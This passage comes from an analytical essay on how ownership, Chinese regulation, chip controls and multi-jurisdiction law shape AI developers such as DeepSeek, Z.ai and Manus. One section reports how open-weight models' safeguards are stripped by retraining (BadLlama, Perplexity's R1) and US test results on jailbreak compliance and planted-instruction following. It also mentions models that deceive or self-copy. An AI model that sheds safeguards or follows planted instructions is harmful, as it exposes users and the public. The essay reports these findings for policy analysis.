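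These investors have no votes, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, which relays a Reuters report. The only exception is China's national AI investment fund, which bought shares directly and can vote and freely sell them. It paid about $150 million for roughly 0.3% of the company, at a $50 billion valuation, so it can't outvote Liang. The fund had at one point planned to lead the round.

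In October, DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more, partly from some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. BGR's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* says 27% of the money came from the state, but the figure is doubtful because the article seems to confuse this round with the earlier one.

The June terms gave Liang a lot of discretion in running DeepSeek. If he held back a model for two months, the investors in his partnership could not vote him out or sell their stakes. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang repeatedly told investors he was still pursuing AGI. He also promised to keep publishing DeepSeek's technology, although some investors want the company to find more ways to charge for it. Liang has therefore used his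 freedom to put research ahead of revenue, but there is no public sign that he has used it to delay a dangerous model.

### What Chinese rules require

China's main rules for chatbots are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023. They cover services for the public in mainland China, but not models that a company uses only for its own research. A developer must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China if its service could influence public opinion, which in practice includes any general chatbot.

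A technical standard sets out how developers should test their models. The developer draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of ordinary ones. The standard covers 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy.

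These tests are a poor measure of catastrophic risk. A pass rate counts a rude answer about a political leader and working instructions for spreading a pathogen as one failure each, and a model could give both and still pass. Under the 2024 version of the standard, developers were supposed to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but the standard included no test for any of these. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, updated in September 2025, discusses such dangers in more detail but isn't binding.

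China also requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents, generally within four hours. That deadline is much shorter than New York's 72 hours for AI incidents, but the Chinese rule is about network attacks and failures. It would probably not cover a model that deceived its developer without causing such an incident.

### Chips and passports

American export controls on advanced chips apply outside the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. The United States claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, so it can block a shipment from Taiwan to Hangzhou that never passes through America.

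High-Flyer stockpiled Nvidia chips before US export controls began in 2022, and DeepSeek later used those chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the 2022 controls. The United States restricted the H800 too in 2023. Liang said in a 2024 interview that his problem was the chip bans, not money.

The Chinese government also influences which chips DeepSeek uses. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The attempt failed, which delayed the model, and DeepSeek went back to training on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek needed approval from both the Chinese and US governments to buy Nvidia's H200s. The United States had just started to license them for China when Reuters reported in January 2026 that China had conditionally approved DeepSeek's purchase.

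A chip shortage can delay a model, but it doesn't necessarily make a developer more careful. Suppose a full set of safety tests needs 500 chips for a month. A developer with 100,000 chips would use 0.5% of its computing power that month on the tests, while one with 10,000 would use 5% and so have more reason to skip some of them.

Travel limits affect DeepSeek's staff more directly. In March 2025 The Information reported that some employees could not travel abroad freely and that High-Flyer was holding their passports. Chinese law also allows non-compete clauses of up to two years for senior and technical staff, if the employer pays them. A researcher who objected to a release would find it harder to leave for a foreign rival than one in San Francisco or even London. The travel limits may also stop DeepSeek's researchers from meeting foreign safety testers in person.

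### The comparison with Z.ai

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, helps separate the effects of ownership from those of nationality. It began at Tsinghua University in Beijing and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Like DeepSeek, it is an ordinary for-profit company with no mission guardian, according to the Future of Life Institute.

| | DeepSeek | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Founder, through his own stake and a partnership he manages | Founders and large investors, with public shareholders |
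| Can investors sell? | Most not for five years | Public shareholders can at any time |
| Published accounts | None required by a stock exchange | Required by the exchange |
| Chinese chatbot rules | Apply | Apply |
| US chip controls | Apply | Apply, with extra restrictions since January 2025 |
| Weights of main models | Published | Published |

The last three rows show what the companies share as Chinese developers, although they publish weights by choice, not because Chinese law requires it. The first three rows show the effects of ownership. Z.ai's loss in 2024 was almost ten times its revenue, so it needed investors' money much more than DeepSeek did at the time. A long delay to a new model would probably hurt Z.ai's share price and make it harder to raise more money. Liang could more easily accept such a delay.

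Z.ai made a stronger public promise than DeepSeek. Like xAI, it agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish a safety framework and not to release a model if it couldn't keep severe risks within the limits it had set. DeepSeek, which was much less well known at the time, didn't sign. Z.ai then missed the February 2025 deadline for its framework, so the promise is only weak evidence that it was more careful. But both companies are Chinese, so nationality can't explain why only Z.ai signed.

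### How Italy blocked an app but not a model

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell it. About a week later, Italy's data-protection authority asked what the company did with Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January, after the app had disappeared from Italian app stores, the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

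By then people had been downloading R1's weights for ten days. Blocking the app had very different effects depending on how someone used the model:

| Way of using R1 in Italy | Does blocking the app stop it? | Who receives the user's text | Who controls the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app | Yes, for most users | DeepSeek | DeepSeek |
| A copy run by a European cloud company | No | The cloud company | The cloud company |
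| A copy on the user's own computers | No | Nobody else | The user |

Italy's order made sense for privacy. A hospital in Milan that ran R1 on its own machines wouldn't send patients' data to China, so the authority had no need to stop it. But if Italy had acted because R1 gave dangerous help with biology, blocking the app would have achieved very little, because anyone, in Italy or elsewhere, could have kept using a downloaded copy. By contrast, Anthropic could obey the American order on Fable 5 within hours because it had never published the model's weights.

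DeepSeek did eventually deal with another Italian regulator, the competition authority, which began investigating in June 2025 whether the company warned users clearly enough that its chatbot makes things up. DeepSeek promised clearer warnings, and the authority closed the case by January 2026. So Italy could still influence the service that DeepSeek ran itself.

### Removing the safeguards

A developer that runs its own model can put filters around it, ban users and fix weaknesses the day it finds them. When it publishes the weights, other people can run the model without the filters and retrain it. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues undid most of the safety training in one of Meta's open-weight models for less than $200. DeepSeek acknowledges in its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 that further training could weaken the model's protections.

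Censorship required by Chinese content rules can also be removed once a model's weights are published. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. Many people would call that an improvement, but someone else could use much the same method to make R1 answer questions about weapons.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested three DeepSeek models in September 2025. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the updated version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. The testers work for a government that sees DeepSeek as a rival, and they tested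 downloaded copies without the filters on DeepSeek's own service, though a criminal would also use a downloaded copy. The results don't cover the models DeepSeek has released since then, including V4-Flash.

Such models may also fall below the computing thresholds in foreign safety laws. A common estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a model is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses at each step and $D$ is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. V3, the model underneath R1, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

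$$C \approx 6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}.$$

The computing power used to train DeepSeek's V3 is about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a thirtieth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The EU can designate models below its threshold, but the three American state laws don't allow this for V3. Chip controls also give Chinese developers a reason to use less computing power, which can keep a capable model below these thresholds.

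### Manus moves to Singapore

A Beijing company called Butterfly Effect developed the early version of Manus, an agent that plans and carries out tasks such as research and programming. The company's founder, Xiao Hong, set up a Singapore company with the same name around 2023, and Manus launched in March 2025. That spring Manus raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, then moved its headquarters and most of its China-based staff to Singapore. It also stopped serving customers in China.

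On 29 December 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta, for a reported price of over $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain (Fortune, 2025). In January, China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with rules on exports, data and investment.

On 27 April 2026, the office in charge of security reviews of foreign investment prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to revoke it, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The statement was one line long and didn't name Meta, as OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) points out. It also gave no reasons. Officials seem to have cared about who would control the agent, and nothing in the public record suggests that they were worried about its safety.

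### Which ties survived the move

A legal analysis from Chambers reconstructs how China could treat an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one as foreign investment in China. Chinese law covers investment made "directly or indirectly", and officials can review a deal that gives a foreigner actual control of key technology. The decision referred to the Manus "project" rather than to shares in the Singaporean company. Chambers infers that officials saw the same product, technology and team as continuing under a new legal owner. The law doesn't allow an appeal.

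Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, reaches a similar conclusion and thinks that moving a headquarters won't protect a company whose technology, staff or data remain closely connected to China. Several of Manus's connections did survive:

- *Founders*. Officials interviewed two executives in March and advised them not to leave China, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Chambers cites. It describes this as guidance, not a formal ban, and the commerce ministry said it was unaware of the matter.
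- *Staff*. The core team came from China, even though all 105 employees worked in Singapore, Tokyo or San Francisco by December 2025.
- *Technology*. Engineers at the Beijing company had built the early version. Xiao still owned 28% of that company in early 2025.
- *Earlier investors*. Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund had backed Manus before Meta bought it, and they had the money and motive to buy it back.

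The founders' position probably gave Beijing the most leverage, because people can't change their nationality or move every relative and asset out of a country as easily as a company can change its registered address, which takes a few weeks. Meta also had revenue at risk. China blocks its apps, but advertisers based in China supplied about $18 billion of its revenue in 2024, far more than it paid for Manus. This gave Meta a good reason not to fight, though nobody has shown that it was why the company complied.

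The US Treasury also investigated Benchmark's investment in Manus, under rules that restrict American investment in some Chinese AI companies. Moving to Singapore therefore didn't stop China or the United States from treating Manus as at least partly Chinese. Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) links to its report that Singapore found no breach of its own law and said it respected other countries' security concerns.

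### Undoing the sale

Meta gave up Manus after China blocked the acquisition, and Caixin reports that earlier shareholders bought the company back for $2 billion. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* had quoted someone briefed on the order who thought it was mainly a warning, since a completed deal is hard to reverse. On 11 August 2026, Manus announced in *A Note to Our Users* that it would delete some users' data from the period since the sale to comply with regulators. It then announced that it had formally resumed independent operations on 1 September, with its founders in charge, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*.

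Returning the shares doesn't fully undo the acquisition, because Meta had already built Manus's technology into some of its products and its engineers still know what they learned. Manus hasn't disclosed how it and Meta divided their intellectual property, according to UDN's *拓陸市場？Manus創始人肖弘在北京成立新公司 全資持股主營AI軟體*.

Manus recovered quickly. In October it raised more than $500 million from Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and earlier backers, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) had reported in June that Manus might become a joint venture incorporated in China. By early December the company was still in Singapore, where it had over 100 employees, and the limits on its founders' travel had ended, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳*. But it was also returning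 to China. It had begun hiring a team to build products for the Chinese market, Global Times reports, and Xiao had set up a new Beijing company that he wholly owns.

A company can avoid some of a country's rules by leaving its market, as Manus did in China in 2025, but only until it returns. If Manus launches a chatbot or agent for the Chinese public, the registration and content rules will probably apply to it again.

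### Do Chinese developers simply follow the state?

People who think the Chinese government controls AI developers can point to the content rules, the passports and the order to undo the Manus sale. The Cairo Review instead uses the term "state steering". The government can influence a developer through registration, government contracts, access to computing power and informal guidance, so it rarely needs to take over the company. It also has a reason to hold back, because heavy control might drive away the researchers and entrepreneurs it depends on.

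The companies' own decisions also count against the simple view. Liang kept control of DeepSeek even though a state fund wanted to lead its first funding round. Despite official encouragement to use Huawei's chips, DeepSeek went back to American ones for training after Huawei's didn't work. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, but DeepSeek didn't. Manus left China, and the government didn't publicly object until an American company bought it. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says the order doesn't prohibit AI companies from going abroad.

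In these cases, the Chinese government acted firmly on political content and foreign control, but left developers much more room on safety testing and publishing weights. A Chinese executive would probably face less government resistance to delaying a dangerous model for two months than to selling the company to Meta. However, these cases don't show that a Chinese developer could defy a direct order.

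The government may also be closing the route that Manus took. Many Chinese startups have used a "red-chip" structure, in which a foreign holding company owns a business that operates in China. According to the law firm Withers, China's securities regulator is pushing companies to list in Hong Kong through a mainland Chinese company instead. Lianhe Zaobao cites reports that the regulator may no longer approve red-chip companies' foreign listings. A founder who wants foreign investors may therefore have to choose the company's home jurisdiction before hiring anyone in China.

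## Applying a national framework to a firm in several jurisdictions

The national frameworks assign each company to one country. Marano and Kostova (2016), in *Unpacking the Institutional Complexity in Adoption of CSR Practices in Multinational Enterprises*, considered every country where a company invests or trades. They studied how the combined pressures of these countries affect a company's corporate social responsibility (CSR) practices, such as following an international environmental standard. They followed 710 American multinationals with ties to more than 100 countries from 2007 to 2011.

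Earlier researchers had mostly compared two sets of demands, those of the parent company and those of a subsidiary's host country. Marano and Kostova argue that a multinational has to deal with the expectations of all its countries at the same time. In simplified form, company $i$'s exposure is

$$E_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,s_j,$$

where $s_j$ is the strength of the pressure in country $j$ and $w_{ij}$ is how much that country matters to the company.

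Most of their hypotheses concern why some pressures affect a company more than others, which they expected to depend on how much the company relies on a country economically, how much the pressures in its portfolio differ, and whether it operates in leading countries with stricter standards. The type of tie also matters, because direct investment commits a company more than trade does. A manufacturer can stop exporting to a country within weeks, but it can't move a factory that quickly. The data supported their hypotheses.

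All 710 companies were American, so their home country can't explain the differences between them. The study is therefore a good test of whether host countries matter, but it can't show whether they matter more than the home country.

### Two studies of European companies

The weights may work differently elsewhere. A student thesis, *The effects of national business systems on European multinational enterprises' CSR adoption* (2016), repeated the study on 467 multinationals from 17 European countries and found that most of the results did not hold. Only the overall strength of the pressures was related to what companies did. Neither stricter standards in host countries nor the intensity of direct investment had a significant effect.

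The thesis counted ties only to 25 European countries and the United States, whose standards may be too similar for a stricter host to make a visible difference. Still, the result suggests that the general idea of a portfolio is better supported than any particular way of weighting it.

*Private governance as regulatory substitute or complement* (2017) examined the labour-rights policies of 629 European multinationals. Companies tended to have stronger policies when workers and other stakeholders had strong legal rights at home, but also when those rights were missing in host countries. The same institution can therefore have opposite effects at home and abroad. For example, if strong unions at home added two points to a company's score and strong unions abroad subtracted two, a researcher who pooled them could conclude that unions have no effect.

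One remedy is to estimate the two effects separately:

$$y_i = \beta_H\,s_{\text{home}} + \beta_F \sum_{j \neq \text{home}} w_{ij}\,s_j + \text{other factors}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the company's conduct, $\beta_H$ is the effect of conditions at home and $\beta_F$ is the effect of conditions abroad.

### Levels above and below the country

Countries are also the wrong unit for analysing many constraints. Taras, Steel and Kirkman calculated in 2016 that about 80% of the variation in people's values lies within countries. Formal institutions vary within countries too. Italy has one legal system, but civil cases take much longer in the south than in the north. For AI developers, the clearest examples of this variation are Californian employment law and Delaware corporate law.

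Other constraints cover many countries at once. The EU's AI Act applies to a developer until it has left all 27 member countries, so a dataset with a separate row for each member would wrongly suggest that the developer could escape the Act by giving up one small market. Researchers should therefore count the territory of each rule as one unit, whether that is a state, a country or a union of countries.

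Patel and Chan (2021) found that differences between firms, rather than industry or country, explained most of the variation in benefit corporations' non-financial performance. Bertrand, Betschinger and Moschieri (2021) studied 1,001 firms in 18 countries and found better social performance at those with foreign chief executives. They think outsiders have to do more to earn local trust. Shahzad, Mousa and Sharfman (2016) found that social performance tended to be better at firms with spare staff but worse at firms with spare money, so a developer with a lot of cash won't necessarily spend it on safety.

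These features of the firm should have their own entries, separate from a country's score. For example, DeepSeek and Z.ai share a home country, but Liang's control of DeepSeek is specific to that firm.

### A separate weight for each kind of condition

To adapt the framework to an AI developer, a researcher should start with one safety choice, because the parties who would object to a two-month delay may not care about a ban on military uses. The next step is to weight each kind of condition by the channel through which it reaches the company. For market, labour-market and financial conditions, the exposure becomes

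$$E_{ik} = \sum_j w_{ijk}\,s_{jk},$$

where $k$ is the kind of condition. A country can now have a large weight for one kind and a small one for another.

| Kind of condition | What to weight by | A tempting but misleading measure |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Share of the sales that the decision puts at risk | Share of users |
| Labour market | Share of the staff who would be hardest to replace | Share of all employees |
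| Financial | Share of the money the company will need soon | Share of the stock held today |
| Legal | No share; check which rules reach the decision | Share of sales |

A firm's average score for employee bargaining power can depend heavily on which employees are counted. Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees at its headquarters and 200 at a laboratory abroad. Headquarters staff can join a rival immediately, so their bargaining power scores 9 out of 10. Laboratory staff have long non-compete clauses, so theirs scores 3. The average across all 1,200 employees is 8. Only 200 of them train the models, 40 at headquarters and 160 at the laboratory, and the average for that group is 4.2.

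| Method | Calculation | Staff bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| Home jurisdiction only | 9 | 9.0 |
| All employees | (1,000 × 9 + 200 × 3) ÷ 1,200 | 8.0 |
| Staff who train the models | (40 × 9 + 160 × 3) ÷ 200 | 4.2 |

If executives mainly fear losing the people who train the models, the last figure best indicates how much executives have to listen to their staff. The first two would greatly overstate this constraint.

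Finance needs a similar adjustment, because weights based on today's shareholdings would miss the influence of a fund that the company hopes will invest in its next round. For markets, the score should reflect competition where the developer sells, regardless of where its competitors are based, since a model made in Hangzhou can take Parisian customers from a Californian company.

Adding the results into one total would be a mistake, because patient investors can't make up for a law that forbids a release, and a permissive law doesn't help a company that is about to run out of money.

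### Why averaging fails for law

The first step is to check whether a law applies to the decision. This can depend on where the company is incorporated, where it sells, where its staff work, who its users are and where its technology came from. A jurisdiction's law can therefore apply even if the company sells little there. Delaware law governs the duties of Anthropic's directors, however few customers the company has in the state. Manus had stopped serving China before Meta bought it, so weighting jurisdictions by sales would have put China's influence at zero.

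Even where sales bring a company under a law, averaging across jurisdictions gives the wrong answer. In the following invented example, a developer sells one model in jurisdictions A, B and C. Each has a list of the kinds of dangerous request the model must refuse, and the longer lists include everything on the shorter ones.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness (kinds of request to refuse) | 2 | 8 | 5 |
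| Share of sales | 60% | 25% | 15% |

The average, weighted by sales, is

$$0.60 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 8 + 0.15 \times 5 = 3.95.$$

No jurisdiction sets its rule at 3.95. A model that refused about four kinds of request would do more than A requires and break the law in B and C.

The developer's ordinary version refuses five kinds, which satisfies A and C. It has three lawful ways to deal with B. It can leave, make the strict version its only version worldwide, or offer the strict version only in B. Let the costs of these options be $L$, $G$ and $S$, in millions of dollars a year. The company picks the cheapest:

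$$\min(L,\,G,\,S).$$

| Case | Leave B ($L$) | Strict version worldwide ($G$) | Separate version for B ($S$) | Kinds refused in A / B / C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | **4** | 5 / 8 / 5 |
| 2 | 10 | **6** | 30 | 8 / 8 / 8 |
| 3 | **10** | 12 | 30 | 5 / no service / 5 |

In case 1, the developer can add a filter that gives only users in B the strict version. In case 2, B requires changes to the training itself. A second model would cost 30, so the developer saves money by giving everyone the strict version, which is an example of the Brussels effect. In case 3, the strict version would also annoy customers elsewhere and cost 12 worldwide, so the developer leaves B.

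The laws and the sales shares are the same in all three cases, so the average is 3.95 each time, but the outcomes differ because the costs differ. B's share of sales matters mainly because it affects the cost of leaving. If B supplied 12.5% of sales and leaving cost 5, the developer in case 2 would leave instead of changing its model everywhere. With the lost share going to A, the average would fall only from 3.95 to 3.20, which would not show that people in B would lose the service and people in A would lose the extra protection.

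### Evasion, enforcement and withdrawal

A company can also ignore the rule. Lancieri and colleagues model regulation as a sequence of moves. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies decide whether to comply or evade. The government can then tolerate evasion or step up enforcement, and a company can withdraw from the market. The sequence has four possible results: no regulation, compliance with local rules, partial evasion and withdrawal.

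Evasion adds a fourth cost to the example, the expected fine, which is the chance of being fined multiplied by the size of the fine. If B fines offenders 12 and catches a quarter of them, the expected fine is 3. That is less than the 4 the developer would pay for a separate version in case 1, so a developer that cared only about money would break the rule. If B caught half of offenders, the expected fine would be 6 and the developer would comply.

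Tougher enforcement doesn't always lead to compliance, though. In case 3, an expected fine of 6 is still cheaper than any lawful option, so the developer keeps evading. If B doubles the fine to 24, the expected fine rises to 12 and the developer leaves B's market. B can get the strict version only by making that version cheaper to provide or its own market more valuable to the developer.

Lancieri and colleagues think governments often tolerate evasion because they lack technical expertise or political will, especially when they need other countries' help to enforce their rules. A company may still comply if it expects stricter enforcement later.

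Events don't always follow the sequence neatly. In Brazil, X complied only after losing access to the market. A researcher would have to record xAI's partial limits on Grok's images as a mixture of compliance and evasion.

The model becomes more complicated when several governments regulate at once. Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible global outcomes. Countries can keep different rules and accept some evasion, agree on common ones, follow the rules of one powerful jurisdiction, or insist on separate national systems whatever the consequences. The first three cases in the example can't produce a common rule, because each government's list is fixed. In reality, governments might prefer to agree on six kinds of request if they saw B losing services and A getting weaker protection.

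A single country can block a large international merger, as China did with Manus. Lancieri and colleagues say that this risk once encouraged competition authorities to bring their merger rules closer together. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects clubs of countries with shared interests to reach similar agreements on AI, but he also expects conflicting interests and high stakes to push governments towards isolation.

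### Rules that conflict

The strictest version satisfied everyone in the example because all three rules pointed the same way. That stops being true if one government requires what another forbids. Let $F_j$ be the set of versions that are lawful in jurisdiction $j$. A company can use one version everywhere only if the sets overlap:

$$F_A \cap F_B \cap F_C \neq \varnothing.$$

When countries' rules are incompatible, a company can still make separate versions of its product if each rule applies only within the country that made it. The worst conflicts involve extraterritorial rules, because two governments may then claim authority over the same act.

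Anthropic came fairly close to such a conflict in 2026. If the American letter about Fable 5 had still been in force when the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August, the office could have demanded access that Anthropic was not allowed to give without American permission. A separate European version wouldn't have helped, because the letter applied to foreign users everywhere. Anthropic would have needed either a licence from the American government or the AI Office's agreement to wait.

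### When one party can veto a decision

An average also doesn't show whether one party can stop a decision alone. If four parties each rate a two-month delay at 9 out of 10 and a fifth rates it at 0, the average is 7.2, but there will be no delay if the fifth party controls the board.

The original definition of managerial discretion handles this better than a weighted score does. If $Z_p$ is the set of actions that party $p$ accepts or can't block, the zone of acceptance $Z$ contains only the actions that appear in every party's set:

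$$Z = \bigcap_p Z_p.$$

A small party can remove an action from $Z$ even when a larger one can't. Delaware's attorney general could get OpenAI to accept conditions that Microsoft's stake doesn't entitle it to impose. Most of DeepSeek's outside investors have no vote.

Vetoes also differ in what they can block. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release, but it has no known power to force one. An investor whose consent a company needs for its next funding round might be able to stop the company from delaying a release. A researcher who recorded only that both had "high influence" would miss that they can affect releases in opposite ways.

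A group can also have a veto that no member has alone. In 2023, a threat to resign by most of OpenAI's staff helped bring Sam Altman back, which a single resignation would not have done. Such groups are harder to identify in advance because nobody knows how many people will act together until they do.

### Moving and lobbying

So far the weights and rules have been treated as fixed, but companies can change both. Lancieri and colleagues describe how companies use differences between jurisdictions to shape or avoid rules. The researchers think the US executive order of January 2025, which withdrew several of the previous administration's AI safety measures, may have encouraged companies to move operations to the United States.

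A company can change some weights much faster than others. Rules that depend on incorporation are easiest to escape, while moving a research team may take years, and some of the team may leave.

Lobbying can be cheaper than any of this. In case 1, complying with B's rule costs the developer 4. If it could spend 1 on lobbying and had an even chance of getting B to adopt C's shorter list, its expected cost would be

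$$1 + 0.5 \times 4 = 3.$$

If the chance of success were the same in each case, lobbying would be worth up to 2 in case 1, 3 in case 2 and 5 in case 3. Companies should therefore lobby hardest against rules they can't confine to one market. This would make the Brussels effect partly self-defeating, because a rule that is likely to spread worldwide gives foreign companies more reason to weaken it before it passes.

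Lancieri and colleagues say that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator to prevent enforcement. The regulator supervises many of these companies for the whole EU. The claim seems too strong as a general description, since the regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, though only after other European authorities overruled its more lenient draft decision.

Because developers can move and lobby, it is also hard to tell whether strict rules make them more careful. If developers in strict jurisdictions are more careful, the rules may be the reason, but careful developers may also be more willing to stay there, or may have supported the rules because they already met them. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the audit law in Illinois.

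### What researchers would need to know

Some of the necessary information is public, but the most useful parts usually aren't.

| Information needed | What outsiders can often find | What usually stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Sales by jurisdiction | Accounts of listed companies | Sales from a particular model; most accounts of private companies |
| Location of key staff | Office locations, rough headcounts | Who could rebuild a model elsewhere, and under what contract |
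| Sources of capital | Prospectuses, announced funding rounds | Side agreements and the investors a company hopes to attract next |
| Legal reach | Statutes, orders, court decisions | Confidential letters and informal requests from officials |
| Costs of each option | Fines and some lost sales | Costs of a separate version, a delay or a withdrawal |
| The safety choice | Releases, published frameworks | Options that executives considered and rejected |

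The costs are the biggest gap because they decided every case in the worked example. Even the company may have only a rough idea of what it would cost to withdraw from a market. It also has a reason to exaggerate the figure when it talks to regulators.

Public documents can mislead researchers about a developer's safety choices. Earlier studies reviewed by Marano and Kostova found that subsidiaries sometimes adopt a practice fully, sometimes adopt only its formal parts and sometimes ignore it. Two developers might publish nearly identical safety frameworks while one runs every test and the other skips half of them. A study that measured safety by whether a developer had a framework would score them equally. Recording conduct, such as how long a company delayed a model and which tests it ran, would be better, but conduct is much harder to observe from outside.

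The public record also overrepresents decisions that became news. The US government's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6's release is public because Altman disclosed it. If another developer agreed to a similar request without disclosing it, researchers would probably count its limited release as voluntary.

### Too few companies to test the model

Even with better data, the sample would be too small. Ioannou and Serafeim had thousands of observations and Marano and Kostova had hundreds of companies, but only a handful of companies develop leading AI models. With so few, a statistical model can appear to explain their behaviour when it does not.

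If a researcher regresses an outcome on $p$ variables that have nothing to do with it, using $n$ independent companies, the share of the variation that the regression seems to explain is on average

$$\mathbb{E}[R^2] = \frac{p}{n-1}$$

under the usual assumptions. Five meaningless variables would seem to explain about 0.7% of the variation among 710 companies, but about 71% among eight. A researcher who tried several sets of weights and kept the best could easily do better still.

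Counting each company as a new case every year would add little evidence, because ownership and headquarters rarely change. The companies also copy and react to one another. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, so the three frameworks aren't independent results.

This objection is decisive against publishing precise weights for AI developers as if they had been measured, but it is weaker against the rest of the method. Researchers don't need a regression to establish that the AI Act covers a model sold in Spain, or that Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of most votes. Comparing costs is also useful without a regression if researchers estimate the costs before they know what the company did. Otherwise they may infer that a separate version was cheap because the company made one, and then use the low cost to explain the decision.

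A fairer test would compare what happens with predictions written in advance, one set based on the home jurisdiction alone and the other on the full set of channels. Gathering enough predictions would take time, since someone guessing by coin toss would get at least six out of eight yes-or-no predictions right about 14% of the time. The European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic offer one opportunity. If the Commission demands changes to how both companies test their agents, a forecast based only on their American headquarters gives no reason to expect them to respond differently from each other, but one based on their European sales, their contracts and the cost of changing their tests might.
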